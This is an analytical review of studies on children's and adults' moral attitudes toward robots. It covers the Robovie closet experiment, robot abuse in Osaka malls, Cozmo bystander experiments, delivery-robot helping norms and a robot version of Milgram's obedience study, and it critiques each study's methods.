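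Children objected to mistreating the Roomba about as strongly as the humanoid robot Nao, although they thought the Roomba felt much less. When asked whether it was okay to hit or yell at each machine, their answers averaged 1.92 for Nao, 1.95 for Alexa and 1.84 for the Roomba, where 3 meant "not okay a lot". Concern for property probably explains part of this. One 10-year-old objected to yelling because "the microphone sensors might break", while another said that the robot would feel really sad. Most parents teach children not to break things long before anyone discusses the minds of machines, so a child's gentleness towards Alexa may owe a good deal to adults even if the child doesn't believe that Alexa can suffer.

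### A robot that objected

Pictures and short videos give children little evidence about a robot. For their 2012 paper *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues gave 90 children much more by having them spend 15 minutes in a US laboratory with Robovie, a humanoid robot developed in Japan. There were 30 children each aged 9, 12 and 15. Robovie greeted them, told them about the coral in an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of them gave. The researchers were controlling Robovie remotely, but when they later suggested to the children that a person at a computer was controlling it, 81% disagreed.

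During the game a second researcher came in and told Robovie that it would have to go into the closet. Robovie replied that this was unfair because it had not finished its turn. "You're just a robot," she answered. "It doesn't matter to you." Robovie then said that her remark hurt its feelings and that it was scared of being alone in the dark, but she led it into the closet anyway. Another researcher interviewed each child for about 50 minutes afterwards. These are the percentages who gave each answer:

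| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn | 70% | 93% | 57% | 73% |
| Robovie should be paid for its work | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
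| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

By comparison, 98% objected to putting a person in the closet and nobody objected to putting a broom there. An objection might have reflected only good manners, so Kahn and colleagues also used a stricter test. To count as reasoning morally, a child had to say that the act would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and to give a reason based on fairness or welfare. This is close to Bicchieri's distinction between a moral conviction and a social norm. By this test, 31% of the children reasoned morally about Robovie and 74% did so about a person.

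The 12-year-olds were no more sceptical overall than the 9-year-olds, but the 15-year-olds were clearly more sceptical. In the studies by Reinecke and Flanagan and their colleagues, children had already become more sceptical before they were 11. Robovie's behaviour could plausibly explain the difference, because a child who has just hugged a robot and heard it plead may think it has feelings, even if the same child would deny them to a robot in a picture. But the studies also asked different questions, and the children who met Robovie grew up before smart speakers were common. The Robovie study did not include adults, so it cannot show whether people keep growing more sceptical after 15.

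Pretence is unlikely to account for all of these answers. In an experiment described by Kahn and colleagues, Rachel Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that things such as a stuffed dog and Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel. Children who said the stuffed dog had feelings said they were pretending, but those who said Pleo had feelings said they were not. This is good evidence that school-age children are not just pretending, but it is weaker evidence about the 4- and 5-year-olds in the later studies.

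### Why older children are more sceptical

Reinecke and colleagues conclude that children may learn during early childhood to see robots as less worthy of moral consideration. This is a reasonable reading, but the decline alone doesn't show whether learning is the cause or, if it is, whether children learn it from other people.

Maturation could produce the same result, since children may get better with age at distinguishing what is alive from what merely moves and talks, regardless of what their parents tell them. Flanagan and colleagues cite research in which older children also attributed fewer human-like capacities to animals and spirits, which suggests that at least part of the change is unrelated to technology.

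A purely general change, however, should lower ratings of everything nonhuman by similar amounts. In the study with the tokens, ratings of feeling fell faster with age for the robot than for the bear or the rock, while ratings of agency fell more slowly for the robot. The older children were approaching the adult view that robots can plan but not feel. This suggests, but does not establish, that they were learning something specific about robots, because the bear and the rock may have started with lower ratings of feeling, which would leave less room for a fall.

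Children might learn this by using machines. A 6-year-old in the study by Flanagan and colleagues said that Alexa can't get upset. "I tried it before", the child explained, and Alexa had only answered that it wasn't sure. If such experiences drive the decline, children who have used more devices should be more sceptical than others of the same age. Flanagan and colleagues found no significant sign of this, but their measure was crude. Parents reported which of four kinds of device their child had ever used, without saying how often or for what, and 87% of the children had used at least one.

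Older children also seem to understand programming better. Flanagan and colleagues described machines programmed to do one thing, such as a Roomba that cleans only the bedroom, and asked children whether the machine could choose to do something else. The odds that a child would say yes fell by 37% with each year of age. Yet children of all ages placed the machines closer to a computer than to a person, and this judgment did not change reliably with age. Since the younger children already thought of the machines as computer-like, the older ones probably had a better idea of what being a computer implies.

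Children can't see a program by watching a robot vacuum cleaner, just as they can't see germs by looking at a dirty hand. In *Trust in Testimony* (2006), Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig argue that children learn about many such hidden things from what other people tell them. Better knowledge of machines may therefore be a result of social influence, as well as an alternative explanation for children's attitudes. A child who hears from a teacher that robots only follow instructions learns about robots and also adopts the teacher's view of them.

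Adults' explanations do not always have the expected effect. The experimenters in Flanagan's study defined "programmed" for 16 children who seemed confused by the word or asked about it. Of these, 13 (81%) then said that the machines could choose to go against their programming, compared with 49% of the other children. The definition evidently did not give most of the children who heard it the adult view, but it probably didn't cause the difference between the groups, since these children were already having trouble with the idea.

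Generations could also differ. The adults in the study by Reinecke and colleagues were 34 on average and grew up without machines that answered their questions. Children who talk to Alexa at five may still view machines more generously at 34. This matters less for the comparison between 5- and 10-year-olds, who were born only a few years apart. But no comparison of different people at different ages can show how one person's views will change.

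### Whether children resemble their parents

If children learn their views of machines at home, they should agree with their own parents more than with other children's parents. *How smart are the smart toys?*, by Druga, Williams and colleagues (2018), reports a small Boston-area study that compared children's views with their parents'. Thirty children aged 4 to 10 and 23 parents, some with more than one child in the study, watched videos of a mouse and a Cozmo robot navigating mazes. They rated how smart each one was, then chose the smarter one. Parents and children took part separately so that neither could copy the other's answers.

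In 21 of the 30 pairs, parent and child chose the same one. This sounds like strong agreement, but most parents and most children chose the robot, so many pairs would have agreed by chance. Suppose that 70% of the parents and 70% of the children chose the robot, and that there was no family influence at all. The expected rate of agreement would be

(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58

or about 17 of the 30 pairs. On that assumption, families account for around four extra agreements, which is too few to show much in so small a study.

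The ratings allow a better test, because Druga and colleagues could compare differences within families with differences between them. With all ages combined, children's ratings were no closer to their own parents' than to those of unrelated participants. Only the 8- to 10-year-olds' ratings were significantly closer to their parents', and Druga and colleagues infer from this that parents heavily influence children's views by the age of eight.

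That age group had only ten children, and the unrelated participants they were compared with included younger children as well as adults. If older children think more like adults in general, their ratings would be closer to their parents' than to the mixed group's, even if their own parents had no special influence on them. Comparing each older child with other children's parents would have been fairer.

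Some parents and children in the interviews agreed, and others did not. A 9-year-old thought the mouse was smarter because it was an animal, whereas humans had programmed the robot. The child's mother also thought the robot was not smart, because it was not alive. But one 7-year-old said robots are "already smart", while the child's mother doubted that the word applied to Cozmo at all. Parents and children can also agree because they own the same devices, or because the child has explained the devices to the parent. And the study asked about intelligence, which adults grant to robots far more readily than feelings, so it is weak evidence of whether families share a view of robots' moral standing.

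### What adults show and tell children

Parents may teach children about machines without mentioning minds. Festerling and Siraj point out that children rarely see adults talking to toys but often see them talking to voice assistants. They suggest that children may therefore take a voice assistant seriously as something to talk to. This is conjecture, but research on infants gives it some support. In a 2010 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues, described by Flanagan and colleagues, 18-month-olds were more likely to look where a robot was looking if they had seen it interact responsively with other people. The infants saw the robot respond to people as well as people treating it as a partner, so the adults' example may have been only part of the reason.

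Parents also react when children misbehave towards machines. In *Parental Responses to Aggressive Child Behavior towards Robots, Smart Speakers, and Tablets*, Naggita, Athiley and colleagues (2022) recruited 332 US parents of children aged 3 to 12. Each parent watched a video of a 20-year-old actress losing a guessing game on a Nao robot, a smart speaker or a tablet. She either gave up calmly, cursed at the device, shook or slammed it, or did both. The parents then imagined their own child behaving this way.

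On a scale from 1 to 5, parents' concern averaged 4.15 after the aggressive videos and 3.02 after the calm ones. Parents were also more likely to say that they would reprimand the child (3.57 against 2.18) or take the device away (3.42 against 1.98) after the aggressive videos. Their concern did not differ reliably between the robot, the speaker and the tablet. Those who were concerned worried mostly about the child, with 29% mentioning a lack of patience or perseverance, 24% a lack of emotional control, 24% aggressive or rude behaviour and 14% bad language.

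A parent with these worries would probably say "calm down" or "we don't talk like that", neither of which implies that the robot can be hurt. Parents might therefore teach children not to mistreat machines without teaching them that machines have feelings. Some parents might say more, because Naggita and colleagues also found more sympathy for the device after the aggressive videos (4.30 against 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 7). A child could also draw a conclusion the parent never intended, for instance that if people get into trouble for hitting something, it must be able to feel the blow. All of this is speculative, since the parents were predicting their own behaviour and the study did not involve any children.

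In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), Caroline van Straten and colleagues had 144 children aged 8 and 9 interact with a Nao robot, and told some of them that it lacked capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness. Those children saw the robot as less alive and less human-like than the other children did. They also trusted it less, but felt just as close to it.

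This experiment is much better evidence that information can change children's beliefs than any comparison of age groups, because the researchers controlled which children received the information. It also suggests that children can be attached to a robot without believing it has feelings. A child may believe a parent who says a robot feels nothing and still be upset when it breaks. However, the experiment did not test whether ordinary remarks at home have the same effect, or how long the effect lasts. A child whose friends all talk about a robot's moods might soon return to the earlier view.

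In Kahn and colleagues' study, every child heard an adult tell Robovie that it was just a robot and that being put in the closet didn't matter to it. Even so, 54% of the children said that putting it there was not all right. One of those who objected agreed that Robovie was just a robot, "but he has like feelings". Because every child heard the adult's remark, the study can't show how much it influenced them. The children had also watched another adult disagree with Robovie about where a coral came from and then concede that Robovie was right, which may have encouraged them to take the robot seriously.

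### The comparison with animals

Children also seem to acquire the adult ranking of humans above animals gradually. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks, Paul Bloom and two colleagues asked adults and children aged 5 to 9 whom they would save in an emergency. The children often chose several dogs over one person, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. Most chose ten pigs over one person. Almost all the adults chose to save one person over 100 dogs or pigs. Marta Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference between children and adults in Poland.

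Wilks and colleagues concluded that people probably learn from their society to strongly prioritize humans over animals. Their evidence has the same basic weakness as the robot studies, because it compares people of different ages. Older children may care less about robots because they have learned that robots don't feel, but a similar explanation is much less plausible for dogs, since most adults believe that dogs feel pain. Adults must therefore be giving more weight to something other than the capacity to suffer, such as being human or having a family who would grieve. Children could pick up that priority from many ordinary practices, including eating meat, even if nobody states it.

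Research on children's reasoning about biology also suggests that children don't simply start out putting humans at the centre. Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin (2010) found that 5-year-olds in a US city used humans as the model for reasoning about other animals, but 3-year-olds did not. They concluded that children acquire this perspective between those ages, at least in cities. Their study was about which living things share bodily properties, not whose life matters more, so it supports the moral claim only indirectly.

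If children learn a general rule that humans come first, it might also affect how they view robots. In that case, the children who put people furthest above dogs should show the least concern for robots, even among children of the same age who see as much feeling in robots. If the two attitudes were unrelated, children would more likely be learning about robots separately, from what they hear about machines or from using them.

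### Separating upbringing from inheritance

Even if children's opinions about machines closely matched their parents', that would not prove that the parents had passed them on. Parents and children also share genes, which could affect how readily they see minds in machines, for example by making them more imaginative or sociable.

Researchers who study other traits often deal with this by comparing twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that scores for robots' capacity to feel correlated at 0.50 between identical twins and at 0.40 between fraternal twins. Under the simplest model, genes and upbringing would account for these shares of the variation between children:

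genes = 2 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.20

shared upbringing = 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30

The remaining half would come from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error. The calculation assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins', which may not be quite true. "Shared upbringing" would include the family's devices and the twins' school as well as their parents' opinions. Adoption studies offer a more direct check on inheritance, because shared genes are unlikely to explain a child's resemblance to adoptive parents.

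In the studies by Reinecke, Flanagan, Kahn and Druga and their colleagues, researchers questioned each child only once, so they could not observe any child's views changing. Nor did they record what parents and teachers say about machines in everyday life. Researchers who returned to the same families every year could test whether parents' opinions predict later changes in their children's, or the reverse. In an experiment, they could control what children hear by randomly assigning half the parents to talk about a new robot as something with feelings and the other half to talk about it as an appliance. They would then need to question the children out of their parents' hearing, and again some months later.

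## How other people present change the way robots are treated

Most of the children in those studies met a robot, or saw a picture of one, with an adult researcher present. Researchers have also watched children around robots in Japanese shopping malls, when they were mostly with other children. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes a trial that Dražen Brščić and colleagues reported in 2015. They sent a remotely operated humanoid robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone stood in its way, the robot politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went the other way. Children blocked its path on purpose, and some went on to hit and kick it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

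In Kahn and colleagues' laboratory, by contrast, 94% of children hugged a Robovie. Those children were mostly older, lived in another country and had spent 15 minutes getting to know the robot, so who they were with is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

### How abuse escalates among children

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita tried to work out how children go from being curious about a robot to kicking it. They traced what nine children who had seriously abused a robot did, from first meeting it to walking away. They used the Trajectory Equifinality Model, a method that maps the different routes by which people reach the same outcome, to build a model with four stages, in which a child approaches the robot, abuses it mildly, abuses it physically and finally abuses it severely. They also identified five events, which they called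 social guides, that seemed to push children on to the next stage.

All nine children had ended up seriously abusing the robot, so their histories could not show whether the same events also happened to children who stopped early. Yamada and colleagues therefore analysed two larger sets of observations. One covered 12 hours and 522 children who visited the area. The other covered 40 hours and 363 children who had physically abused the robot, some of whom went further than others. All five events were associated with the expected behaviour:

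| What others did | What a child was then more likely to do | Children observed |
|---|---|---|
| Were present near the robot | Approach it | 522 visitors |
| Abused it mildly | Abuse it mildly | 522 visitors |
| Abused it physically | Abuse it physically | 522 visitors |
| Joined in with the child's abuse | Abuse it more seriously | 363 physical abusers |
| Encouraged the child | Abuse it more seriously | 363 physical abusers |

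These totals work out to about 44 children an hour visiting the robot in one set of observations and about 9 an hour physically abusing it in the other. If the two sets came from similar hours, roughly one visitor in five physically abused the robot.

The last two events have close counterparts in research on school bullying, which Tan and colleagues drew on for their experiment with the toy robot Cozmo. Bullying researchers distinguish between assistants, who join in, reinforcers, who encourage the bully or provide an audience, and defenders, who take the victim's side. None of the five events involves a defender, because Yamada and colleagues set out to explain how abuse gets worse. But children can also restrain one another, as some did when they told newcomers to pet Shelly, the robot tortoise. A model built from the histories of nine abusers would probably not include this kind of restraint.

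Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues asked children in the Osaka mall why they had abused the robot. Over 13 days they obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged 5 to 9 whose abuse had been serious. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% of them described the robot as human-like and only 13% as machine-like. About half thought it could perceive the abuse, and IEEE Spectrum reports that half thought their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for it. These are different beliefs, since a child could think the robot noticed a kick without thinking the kick hurt. Because the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot, they could not tell whether children who left it alone had different beliefs.

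In Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children*, 35% of the children said they had bullied the robot for enjoyment, 22% out of curiosity and 17% because they were following others. Elektor puts the number of children at 28, but all three percentages correspond to whole numbers of children out of 23 and none does out of 28, so the 17% is almost certainly four children.

Children's own explanations are a poor measure of influence, so the low figure of four out of 23 could be wrong in either direction. A child whom an adult has just stopped for kicking a robot has a good reason to blame somebody else, which would make the figure too high. But a child who joined in because the others were laughing might truthfully say that it was fun, and the researchers would then have counted enjoyment rather than influence.

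### Why the mall studies do not prove influence

The correlations that Yamada and colleagues found could arise even if the children ignored one another, because they share the same surroundings.

Suppose that adults are near the robot on half of all afternoons, and that each child who visits then has a 10% chance of hitting it. On the other afternoons there are no adults about, and each child's chance is 40%. Now take two children who visit on the same afternoon and act independently. If one of them hits the robot, the chance that the other does is

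(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.085 / 0.25 = 34%

If the first child leaves the robot alone, the chance that the other hits it is

(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.165 / 0.75 = 22%

A researcher who recorded only the children's behaviour would find that they were about one and a half times as likely to hit the robot when another child did, even though the children had not influenced each other.

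Brščić and colleagues developed a statistical model of when children abused a robot in an Osaka mall, and found that abuse happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. The robot then used this model to estimate its risk from the length of an encounter, how crowded the place was, and whether the people around it were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. A child taller than that would have counted as an adult. When the risk was high, the robot headed for taller people or a busier area, and this reduced abuse there.

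The adults may have restrained the children, but moving towards the adults also took the robot away from the children who were bothering it. It might have escaped just as much abuse by retreating to an empty corridor. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having the robot retreat the same distance each time, sometimes towards adults and sometimes away from everyone.

Selection could contribute too, if boisterous children go to malls together. Children who crowd round a robot may also make it easier for the next child to abuse simply by blocking its way, without changing anyone's opinion of the robot or of what is acceptable.

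Peers still seem likely to have some influence. Shared surroundings can easily explain why several children hit a robot on the same afternoon, but they explain less well why children went further when others cheered them on. The order of events matters, though, because onlookers may be more inclined to cheer a child who is already kicking hard. The mall studies cannot show how much abuse would have happened if each child had met the robot alone.

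According to Nishiwaki and colleagues, Yamada and colleagues recommended preventing the first act of robot abuse, since abuse is very hard to stop once many children are involved. Nishiwaki and colleagues tested this idea in a laboratory, where children could obstruct a robot that showed one of several kinds of anger. Children obstructed the robot less often when it showed "furious" anger, which meant speaking in a louder, faster and higher voice while turning from side to side and swinging an arm. A quieter, restrained anger and a teacherly scolding did not reduce obstruction.

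That experiment examined how the robot affected a single child, but researchers could use the same behaviour to study how children influence each other. On randomly chosen days, a robot in a mall could act angry at the first child who blocked its way, which should reduce how much abuse later visitors saw. If children who arrived after the outburst abused the robot less than children on other days, the most likely reason would be that they had seen less abuse. The robot would have to treat these later arrivals the same way every day, or its own behaviour could explain the difference.

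### Adults who see someone abuse a robot

In a laboratory, researchers can control who is present and what they do. Tan and colleagues had 48 adults watch a confederate mistreat a robot, Cozmo, following a script in which the abuse steadily escalated. During the first part of a memory task he only spoke to the robot, beginning with "stop looking" and moving on to "stupid toy" and cruder insults. During the second part he also lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and finally knocked it over. The experimenter had left the room and shut the door because the researchers thought an authority figure might affect how people behaved.

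Cozmo's reaction to the abuse varied between sessions. In some it ignored the abuse, in others it acted sad and then angry, and in the rest it looked sad, lowered its head and shut down for 15 seconds. The confederate's insults were the same each time, but participants judged the verbal mistreatment to be worse when the robot shut down (an average of 6.63 on a scale from 1 to 7) than when it showed sadness and anger (5.13) or did nothing (5.06). They were also more distressed by the shutdown than by the emotional display (5.71 against 4.46).

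The robot's reaction to abuse had no reliable effect on how many people intervened. Tan and colleagues suggest that an angry robot may have looked able to defend itself. In five answers about why they had helped, people also complained that the robot was annoying. All five came from sessions in which it kept making angry noises, so some people intervened to stop the noise.

Nobody took the test beside a person who was kind to Cozmo or ignored it, and the robot never fell over by accident. We therefore cannot tell whether the 45 people who set Cozmo upright were reacting to the abuse or would have picked up any robot lying on its side.

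The explanations that 21 people gave for not intervening are better evidence of the confederate's effect. Two members of the research team defined categories, and two other coders assigned each answer to one or more of them. Five people said it was not their place to tell someone else how to act, and three said they did not know the confederate. Counting the person who feared his judgment for caring about the robot, nine reasons concerned other people. Only five were that the treatment did not call for intervention, for example because the robot was just a toy. Some people may have found it easier to cite good manners than to admit that they hadn't cared, but many apparently held back to avoid a confrontation with a stranger.

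One participant did nothing because they "felt someone else would be watching". This resembles what John Darley and Bibb Latané called diffusion of responsibility. In their 1968 experiment, students overheard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Believing that others are present can therefore make people less likely to help, even if nobody speaks against the victim. Tan and colleagues' participants had good reason to feel responsible, because their only companion was the culprit. In a busy mall, each passer-by could assume that another shopper or the staff would deal with it.

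Peers do not reliably defend human victims either. In research that Tan and colleagues cite, children spontaneously intervened in 20 to 25% of bullying episodes. When a confederate was rude to Cozmo, a toy robot, more than half of the adults present said something to discourage it, but they were in much less danger than the children because the confederate never threatened them.

People who are alone also react to the abuse of robots. For *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, published in 2025, Fan Yang and colleagues had 201 adults watch one of three videos on their own computers. In one, a person broke the legs of a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell over. In the third, people shoved and taunted a humanoid. On average, participants reported over a third more anger about the two-legged robot and the humanoid than about the spider-like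 robot.

Webcam software that scored their facial expressions gave a different result. People who watched the two-legged robot showed more anger than the rest, but those who watched the humanoid showed hardly more than those who watched the spider. The software may have missed some of their anger, or some people may have reported what they thought they ought to feel. The videos also showed different kinds of abuse, so the robot's appearance may not be the only reason for either result. Yang and colleagues did not vary who else was present. Someone who is angry when watching alone might say nothing if a friend were laughing at the same video.

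### Robots as bystanders

Connolly, Mocz and colleagues (2020), in *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment*, varied how bystanders behaved, using robots as the bystanders. Each of their 30 adult participants worked with a confederate and three Cozmo robots on building tasks with wooden blocks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, a yellow Cozmo made occasional mistakes, and the confederate called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. After each incident, the yellow Cozmo displayed a sad face and shut down for ten seconds. For some participants, the other two robots turned towards it and looked sad as well, while for the rest they did nothing.

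Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. Connolly and colleagues counted strong interventions, such as blocking the abuse or saying "Don't do that", and weak ones, such as checking the robot afterwards or telling it "It's OK yellow". But participants who saw sad bystanders reported no more empathy for the yellow robot than other participants did, and did not think the confederate had treated it any worse. If these answers were accurate, the sad bystanders changed what participants did without changing how they saw the yellow robot.

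The researchers offered three possible explanations to IEEE Spectrum. People may have felt empathy without being aware of it. The robots' sadness may also have drawn attention to the confederate's behaviour, so that people came to see him as an outsider and found it easier to oppose him. Or the sad robots may have had no effect, while the indifferent ones discouraged people from helping by making inaction look normal in the group. The experiment cannot rule out this last explanation, because every participant had two other robots at the table. A group with no bystander robots would have shown whether sadness increased intervention, indifference reduced it, or both.

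Adults may not take their cue from robots in this way. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked people to compare the lengths of lines after three small humanoid robots had given their answers aloud. When the robots gave the same wrong answer, children aged 7 to 9 often went along with it, but adults did not. But adults can easily see which line is longer. They may be less sure whether to interfere when a stranger mistreats a robot, and people who are unsure are more likely to look to others.

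A researcher also pointed out to participants that the sad robots "looked sad for him", so participants heard a human comment as well as seeing the robots' gestures. The comment presented the yellow Cozmo as something its companions could pity, and may have suggested that people were supposed to care. To separate the effects of the comment and the gestures, the experiment would need some sessions in which the robots looked sad and nobody mentioned it, and others in which someone made a sympathetic remark while the robots did nothing.

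Participants who did not intervene gave reasons similar to those in the earlier Cozmo experiment. Six thought the robots had no feelings or that the abuse would not break the yellow one. Five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the confederate, and two worried about disrupting the task. Nine of these thirteen had seen the indifferent robots and four had seen the sad ones. The experiment had only 30 participants, so the result could have changed considerably if two or three people had behaved differently.

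Marynel Vázquez, one of the researchers, also described an incident in a pilot version of the study. The robot mistakenly destroyed a structure that the participant and the confederate had built. After the confederate abused it, the participant mildly mistreated a robot too. The participant may have been copying the confederate, as the mall studies suggest can happen, but they also had a grievance. The researchers then changed the script to make the robot's mistakes less serious.

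Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that both Cozmo experiments used small robots in a laboratory with only two people present, and that nobody knows how well the results would apply in public places. A delivery robot is also much less endearing than a Cozmo, and a stranger in the street may be more frightening than a student who is losing a game.

### Learning from watching others help

Bystanders can also set a good example. In *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) tested whether watching people and robots help one another changes how obliged people feel to help a robot. The participants were 210 native English speakers in the US, mostly unfamiliar with delivery robots. They watched videos of a simulated city in 2050 with roughly equal numbers of pedestrians and delivery robots on its streets.

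In the videos, one character warned another about an approaching car, told it that a road was closed, or picked up misplaced trash. Chi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to watch robots helping people, people helping robots, or people helping people. Participants rated how far the kind of help they were watching was expected, on a scale where −10 meant prohibited, 0 allowed, 5 encouraged and 10 required. They did this just before the first helpful acts, and again after two rounds of videos. They then saw similar situations from a pedestrian's point of view and rated how far they themselves ought to help, when a robot needed it and when a person did. The average ratings were:

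| Participants watched | Norm for that kind of help, before | The same norm, after | Own obligation to help a robot | Own obligation to help a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots helping people | 2.58 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| People helping robots | 3.19 | 4.72 | 2.23 | 4.58 |
| People helping people | 4.01 | 6.99 | 1.58 | 4.49 |

Participants who had watched robots help people felt almost as obliged to help a robot as to help a person. The other two groups felt much less obligation to robots. Chi and colleagues explain the result by reciprocity, the sense that one should return help, though they note that watching people help robots might have been expected to teach the lesson more directly. Among participants who had watched robots help people, those whose belief in reciprocity had risen most also felt more obliged to help robots.

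This is mainly an effect of the robots' behaviour. Only the middle group saw people set an example by helping robots, and its average rating of 2.23 was 0.65 higher than that of the group that saw people helping people. That gap was small compared with the variation between individuals, as the standard deviations in these two groups were roughly 3.6 and 4.4 points. The robots' own helpfulness made a bigger difference, with a gap of 2.08 between the group that watched helpful robots and the middle group.

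After the videos, participants in the middle group rated a pedestrian's duty to help a robot at 4.72, close to "encouraged", but their own duty at only 2.23. Chi and colleagues suggest that people may not adopt a norm when they only watch it from outside and see nobody enforce it. That would fit Bicchieri's theory, in which norms depend partly on what others expect.

However, the drop was nearly the same in the group that watched people helping people. They rated a pedestrian's duty to help another person at 6.99 and their own at 4.49, a drop of 2.50, compared with 2.49 in the middle group. People may have held themselves to a lower standard than pedestrians in general, or the change of viewpoint in the videos may have lowered their ratings. In either case, the drop is not evidence that people are especially reluctant to adopt norms about robots.

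Every group watched someone help before rating its obligations, so the experiment has no neutral baseline. The 1.58 in the bottom row cannot serve as one, because watching people help only each other may have made robots seem like outsiders and lowered participants' sense of obligation. The table is therefore compatible with helpful robots raising concern, purely human helping lowering it, or both. The rise in each group's view of the norm does not settle the matter, because participants answered the same question twice and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Chi and colleagues could have checked both points with a group that watched the same streets without any helping.

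People can also feel obliged to help a robot without having moral concern for it. A pedestrian might tell a robot that the road is closed so that somebody's dinner arrives on time. Participants who thought robots were poor at understanding social situations were more inclined to say that people should help them, especially if they knew little about delivery robots. They may have seen helping as making up for the machine's limitations, much as someone might free a shopping trolley caught on a kerb. Like most online experiments of this kind, this one recorded what people said about imaginary situations, so it did not test whether they would actually stop to help.

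### Testing what peers say about a machine

None of these experiments varied what human companions said about whether a machine can be wronged, which would most directly test whether peers change moral concern. Zhou and colleagues' experiment on how empathy spreads used a method closer to that test, but its victims were human.

A simple first study would replace those victims with robots. Participants would watch someone damage a robot and see a rating of what another viewer supposedly felt, showing strong sympathy in one group and very little in another. A third group would see no rating, so researchers could tell whether sympathy raised concern or coldness lowered it. They would also need to ask separately about the robot's capacity to feel and how wrong it was to damage it. If peers changed only the second answer, they would have changed what people consider acceptable without persuading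 them that the robot had a mind.

A face-to-face version could measure behaviour too, but it would need far more people than the Cozmo experiments had. Suppose that half of participants would stop someone from hurting a robot after a companion had dismissed it as a toy, and that 70% would do so after the companion had expressed pity for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need about

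7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

participants in each group, or 270 with a third group whose companion expressed no opinion. Tan and colleagues had eight people in each version of their experiment. If the true difference were only 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%, the number in each group would rise to about 384.

Each session with Cozmo took around 40 minutes, so 270 of them would take 180 hours. An online experiment would be much quicker, and could replace the damaged robot with a chatbot conversation. But an anonymous comment on a screen probably puts less pressure on people than someone sitting beside them, so a friend's opinion might still affect them even if the comment didn't.

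## What authorities, labels and information do to people's judgments

Tan and colleagues had good reason to keep the experimenter out of the room during the Cozmo experiment, because participants tend to do what a researcher asks and believe what a researcher says. Outside the laboratory, people similarly defer to teachers, manufacturers and scientists. An authority can order people to harm a machine, introduce it as a character or as equipment, or tell them facts about it that they did not know.

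### Orders to hurt a robot

Research on such orders goes back to Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s. Each participant acted as a teacher who had to give a learner an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The learner, an actor who received no shocks, protested more and more and begged the teacher to stop. In the version where teacher and learner sat in the same room, 40% of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

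Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated that version with a robot as the learner. They told 20 students and employees of a Dutch technical university that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. Participants had to teach it 20 word combinations and add 15 volts after every shock. The robot shook its arms, made faces and said things like "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." If anyone wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue. All 20 participants went to 450 volts.

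The gap between 100% and 40% is too large to put down to chance, and it is hardly surprising that people would sooner shock a robot than a man. But 20 people are too few to show that nobody would refuse. If 14% of similar people would refuse, the chance of finding no refusals among 20 would be

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the true figure could plausibly be as high as one in seven. The participants also came from a different country and generation from Milgram's, and some may have heard of his experiment.

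Their obedience is much harder to interpret. Milgram's results are disturbing because his participants apparently thought they were hurting someone and carried on. With a robot, people could go to 450 volts for different reasons. Someone who is sure that the robot feels nothing has no reason to disobey, and is doing the job they agreed to do for five euros. Another person might suspect that the robot is suffering but give in to the experimenter. A third might take the experimenter's calm as evidence that the robot feels no pain, reasoning that whoever built it would know if it did.

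Bartneck and colleagues report that participants showed compassion for the robot, so at least some of them were probably not indifferent. But the experiment had no group that could choose the voltage freely. When Milgram gave participants that choice with a human learner, nearly everyone stayed at the low end. Without a similar group for the robot, nobody can tell how much the order influenced participants' decision to go up to 450 volts.

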